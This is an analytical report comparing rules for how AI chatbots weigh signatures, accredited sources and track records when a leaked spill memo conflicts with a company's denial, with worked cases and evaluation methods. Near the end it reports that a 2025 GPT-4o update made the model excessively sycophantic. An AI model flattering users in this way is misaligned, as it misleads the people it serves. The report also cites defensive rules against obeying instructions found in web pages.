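NewsGuard (2026) applies a stricter version of the rule in a chatbot it launched in June. The chatbot answers only from about 12,000 sources that the company's journalists rate reliable, out of more than 36,000 they have rated. The 12,000 include one-person newsletters, opinion sites and the websites of local governments and hospitals. NewsGuard reports that leading chatbots repeat false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time, but its announcement includes no equivalent figure for its own chatbot.

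If the resident asked this chatbot about the spill, it could mention the memo only after one of those sources had written about it. The chatbot also uses a catalogue of 64,000 false claims that NewsGuard has debunked, which should help it reject old hoaxes but can't show whether a new leak is genuine.

The rule's main weakness is that an audit or rating covers an outlet's general practices, so it can't show that a particular story is true, and a first-hand document can't qualify without an editor's help. Supporters can fairly reply that journalists at accredited outlets are among the people best able to check such a document. A system could also apply the rule only when it compares news reports, and assess original documents separately.

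### Track record on the topic

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "reliability tracking", which would score public figures and organisations on their past statements. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes a process along these lines:

1. Collect the person's or organisation's past public statements.
2. Pick out specific claims, record their dates, and sort them into facts, predictions and promises.
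3. Have an AI model check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what the speaker did.
4. Combine the results into a score for each type of claim, and flag topics on which the speaker is unusually unreliable.

The last step matters most for the resident. Suppose that a system has checked 200 of the chemical company's statements, ten of them about accidents at its plants. A standard way to avoid reading too much into a few cases is to estimate reliability as

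(correct claims + 1) / (checked claims + 2)

| Source | Checked | Correct | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, on all subjects | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| The company, on its own accidents | 10 | 3 | 33% |
| The memo's author | 0 | 0 | 50% |

These figures are invented, but a company could easily be accurate about its products and unreliable about its accidents, and an overall score would hide that difference. The memo's author gets 50% only because the system has no track record for them, and other evidence should quickly outweigh that figure.

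Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, and considers the technology more or less feasible already. The harder problem is deciding which past claims were true. For controversial subjects, it suggests letting users choose the sources they trust, but then a user who trusts a company could get a score based on that company's own account. Speakers could also improve their scores by making only safe, dull claims or deleting embarrassing ones, so Forethought proposes tracking who does this. Signed and time-stamped statements would help, because a company couldn't easily disown them later.

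The main objection is that the design is for public actors, so it does little for a safety manager with one memo. A system can at least treat an empty record as unknown rather than bad, but it needs another way to assess documents from people without a history.

### Attribution only, or one clue among several

A more modest rule would use signatures only to settle who published a statement. This fits Jia and colleagues' recommendation to judge each verification method by the specific claim it can support. Under this rule, an AI system would use the signature on the company's denial to tell the resident whether the company really issued it, but would give the denial no extra weight when judging whether the spill happened.

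The system still has to choose between the denial and the memo, which critics could say is the hardest part of the problem and is ignored here. But the system can use other evidence to make that choice, and some of that evidence depends on knowing who is speaking. For example, the company's poor record on accidents is relevant only if the denial really came from the company.

The fifth rule treats a signature as one clue, and weighs it according to the question and who could have signed. The view of Gregory and WITNESS that provenance is a signal comes closest to this, though they didn't write a rule for AI systems. The rule differs from the attribution rule mainly in how it handles missing and partial information. If the company signs 98% of its press releases, and 1% of forgeries carry a signature that passes the check, then by the earlier calculation a missing signature divides the odds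 that a release is genuine by about fifty. If only 3% of honest protesters sign their videos, a missing signature lowers the odds by about 2%. The rule can also give some weight to an anonymous proof that one of 200 employees signed a memo.

This flexibility makes the rule harder to predict and audit. Somebody has to estimate those percentages, and a model that chooses its own weights might follow its existing preference for official sources. An AI company could address this by publishing its estimates and giving a missing signature no weight where it has no data.

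### What AI companies tell their models

The AI companies' own rules cover reliable sources in general terms. In the October 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. On subjects with several viewpoints, the models should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention according to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is.

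These instructions leave open how a model should recognize a reliable source. A model that counted pages to judge how widely a claim is accepted would favor the company, because five pages repeat its denial. But OpenAI also told its models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. A chatbot that had read the memo, considered it credible and mentioned only the denial would probably break that rule. If a ranking system had already removed the memo, the model would not have seen it and so could not be withholding it deliberately. Rules for models therefore need matching rules for the search systems that supply their sources.

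OpenAI's Model Spec says that if local law requires a model to omit information that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A chatbot could do the same when it excludes sources, for example by stating that it searched only accredited outlets.

OpenAI also warned that a random web page "should not be trusted at all", but this was about obeying instructions hidden in the page, not about believing its facts. A signed page shouldn't be able to direct the model either, even if the signature justified more confidence in the page's origin.

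OpenAI has since updated the document, on 18 August 2026, to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This is relevant if the resident asks, "Why did the plant spill solvent?", which assumes that the spill happened. OpenAI's summary of the update doesn't mention any change to the guidance on reliable sources.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, released in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. It asks Claude to be appropriately skeptical of unreliable websites and treat instructions in the material it reads as information rather than commands. This is sensible, but a document-sharing site might look unreliable even when a document on it is genuine. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution.

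### Four cases

The differences between the five rules are easiest to see when each faces the same cases:

- **Forged press release.** An unsigned release in the company's name admits the spill. The company signs nearly all its real releases.
- **State denial and leak.** The environment ministry signs a statement that there was no spill. Somebody anonymously posts laboratory results that show solvent in the river.
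- **Unnamed official.** A newspaper signs an article in which an unnamed ministry official confirms the spill.
- **Protest video.** An unsigned video from an old phone shows guards beating protesters at the plant gate.

| Rule | Forged press release | State denial and leak | Unnamed official | Protest video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed material first | Ranks below the company's real statements | Puts the denial first and may drop the leak | Ranks high, even if the reporters checked nothing | Ranks below signed pages |
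| Accredited outlets first | Ranks low unless an accredited outlet repeats it | Depends on what accredited outlets report | Ranks high if the newspaper is accredited | Ranks low until an accredited outlet uses it |
| Track record on the topic | May wrongly benefit from the company's record | The ministry's past denials count; the leaker has no record | The newspaper's similar stories count | The person filming probably has no record |
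| Attribution only | Flagged as probably not from the company | Confirms who issued the denial, but favors neither side | Confirms who published the article, but not who the official is | No effect |
| One clue among several | The missing signature counts heavily against it | The missing signature hardly counts against the leak | The signature confirms the publisher; the reporters' checks matter more | The missing signature hardly counts; other footage matters more |

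The forged press release is the best case for signatures. Four of the rules offer some protection against it, and the track-record rule would too if it verified identity first. Ranking signed material first is the weakest of the four when the company hasn't yet made a statement, because there is no genuine statement to rank above the forgery.

The rules differ most on the state denial. Ranking signed material first favors the ministry because its denial is signed, regardless of whether solvent reached the river. The track-record rule does better if someone independent has documented earlier false denials by the ministry, but such documentation is least likely in countries where the government controls the press.

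A signature can't show whether the newspaper's reporters checked the unnamed official's claim. Accreditation and a good record on similar stories are better evidence of that. The system should also consider whether the official was speaking against the ministry's wishes or giving an authorised briefing.

If a system waits for an accredited outlet to cover the protest video, people could learn about the violence days late. But the video could be old footage from another city. To check, the system could compare the buildings with street photographs and look for other recordings from the same afternoon. If the guards' employer released signed footage from its own cameras, the signature would help show where the footage came from, but not what the company had left out.

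The attribution rule makes the fewest serious errors in these cases, but only because it leaves truth to be judged by other evidence. Topic-specific track records would supply much of that evidence. The one-clue rule also helps when a company has good data on who signs.

### What if fakes flood in?

If an AI system doesn't penalize unsigned claims, people could use AI models to produce thousands of convincing fake leaks. This is a serious objection to both the attribution rule and the one-clue rule. Penalizing missing signatures wouldn't solve the problem, since many honest leakers can't sign their claims either.

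Independent checks can help more. Suppose that only one in 100 supposed leaks is genuine, and that a check against public records passes 80% of genuine documents and 2% of fakes. A document that passes has a 29% chance of being genuine:

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.29

If a claim also passes a second, independent check that is equally good, the chance that it is true rises to about 94%. The system could therefore let anyone submit a claim, but decide how prominently to show it based on the checks it passes.

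These invented numbers overstate the benefit of the second check. A forger who has studied the public records could write a fake that passes both, in which case the second adds little. Requiring both checks would also reject 36% of genuine leaks. Checking thousands of documents costs money, so a system might first group near-identical claims and check only those that address a question somebody has asked.

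### How to report a claim that nobody has confirmed

A chatbot can mention the memo's claim without asserting it. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another. In the approved answer, the model attributes the interest to reports and adds that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI rejects both an answer that presents the takeover as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation.

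An answer to the resident could follow the same pattern:

> The company says its plant released nothing harmful into the river in March. An unsigned memo posted online describes a solvent spill on 11 March. It appears to be by the plant's safety manager, but nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote it. Water readings from that day, or an independent account from another employee, would help establish whether the spill happened.

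This tells the resident where each claim came from and what evidence to look for. The answer should also mention any evidence that points the other way, such as a water company test that found no solvent in the river just below the plant that afternoon.

Repeating a rumor can do harm even when a chatbot attributes it. "An anonymous post accuses this nurse of theft" may accurately describe the post and still ruin an innocent person's life. A chatbot should consider how serious the accusation is, whether the subject is a private person, and whether anything in the claim can be checked. OpenAI tells its models to leave out uncertain details that aren't essential to the answer. An answer to the resident needs to mention the reported spill but not the safety manager's name, and a person named by mistake could lose their job.

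The wording should also reflect the strength of the evidence. If the tank number matches public records and two engineers have confirmed the account, the phrase "an unverified memo" would understate the evidence. OpenAI's models avoid giving percentages by default, so the answer would have to describe what has and hasn't been confirmed.

### How to test a rule

Researchers could begin with what Forethought calls flip tests, which change who holds a position and keep everything else the same. Forethought suggests them for detecting an AI model's bias towards its own developer, but they would also work for signatures. Researchers could give a system the company's denial with and without a valid signature, then ask how likely it is that the company issued the denial and how likely it is that the spill happened. The signature should change the system's confidence that the company issued the denial.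 It should change the system's confidence in the spill much less, and only as far as the denial's origin is evidence about whether the spill happened.

A flip test can reveal an unjustified preference, but it can't show which rule gives the most accurate answers. To measure accuracy, researchers would need settled disputes, including genuine leaks, hoaxes, and both true and false official denials. They could give each system only the documents available at the time. The events should be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the outcomes.

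The scoring should penalize missed truths as well as repeated falsehoods. Suppose that 20 of 100 unsigned leaks were genuine. A system that ignored them all would never repeat a hoax, but it would miss all 20 true stories. One suitable measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the probability a system gave each claim and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Giving every leak a probability of zero would score 0.20, while giving each one 20% would score

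0.20 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.80 × (0 − 0.20)² = 0.16

A system that could tell some genuine leaks from hoaxes would do better still. Researchers should also count how often each kind of source, such as exiled newspapers, appears in the final answer. They could then keep adding fakes to see when each rule fails.

Settled disputes aren't a fair sample, since journalists and courts investigate some leaks and ignore others. A claim about a small local spill may never be resolved. Researchers could partly correct for this by paying investigators to check a random sample of unsigned claims. This would be slow, but it would also provide the missing data on how often such claims are true.

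Companies would also have to test whether their models follow the rule they chose. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's published rules. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI now has tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Similar tests of how models treat sources could include the four cases above, with the signatures, outlets and facts varied so that a model couldn't pass by memorising the answers.
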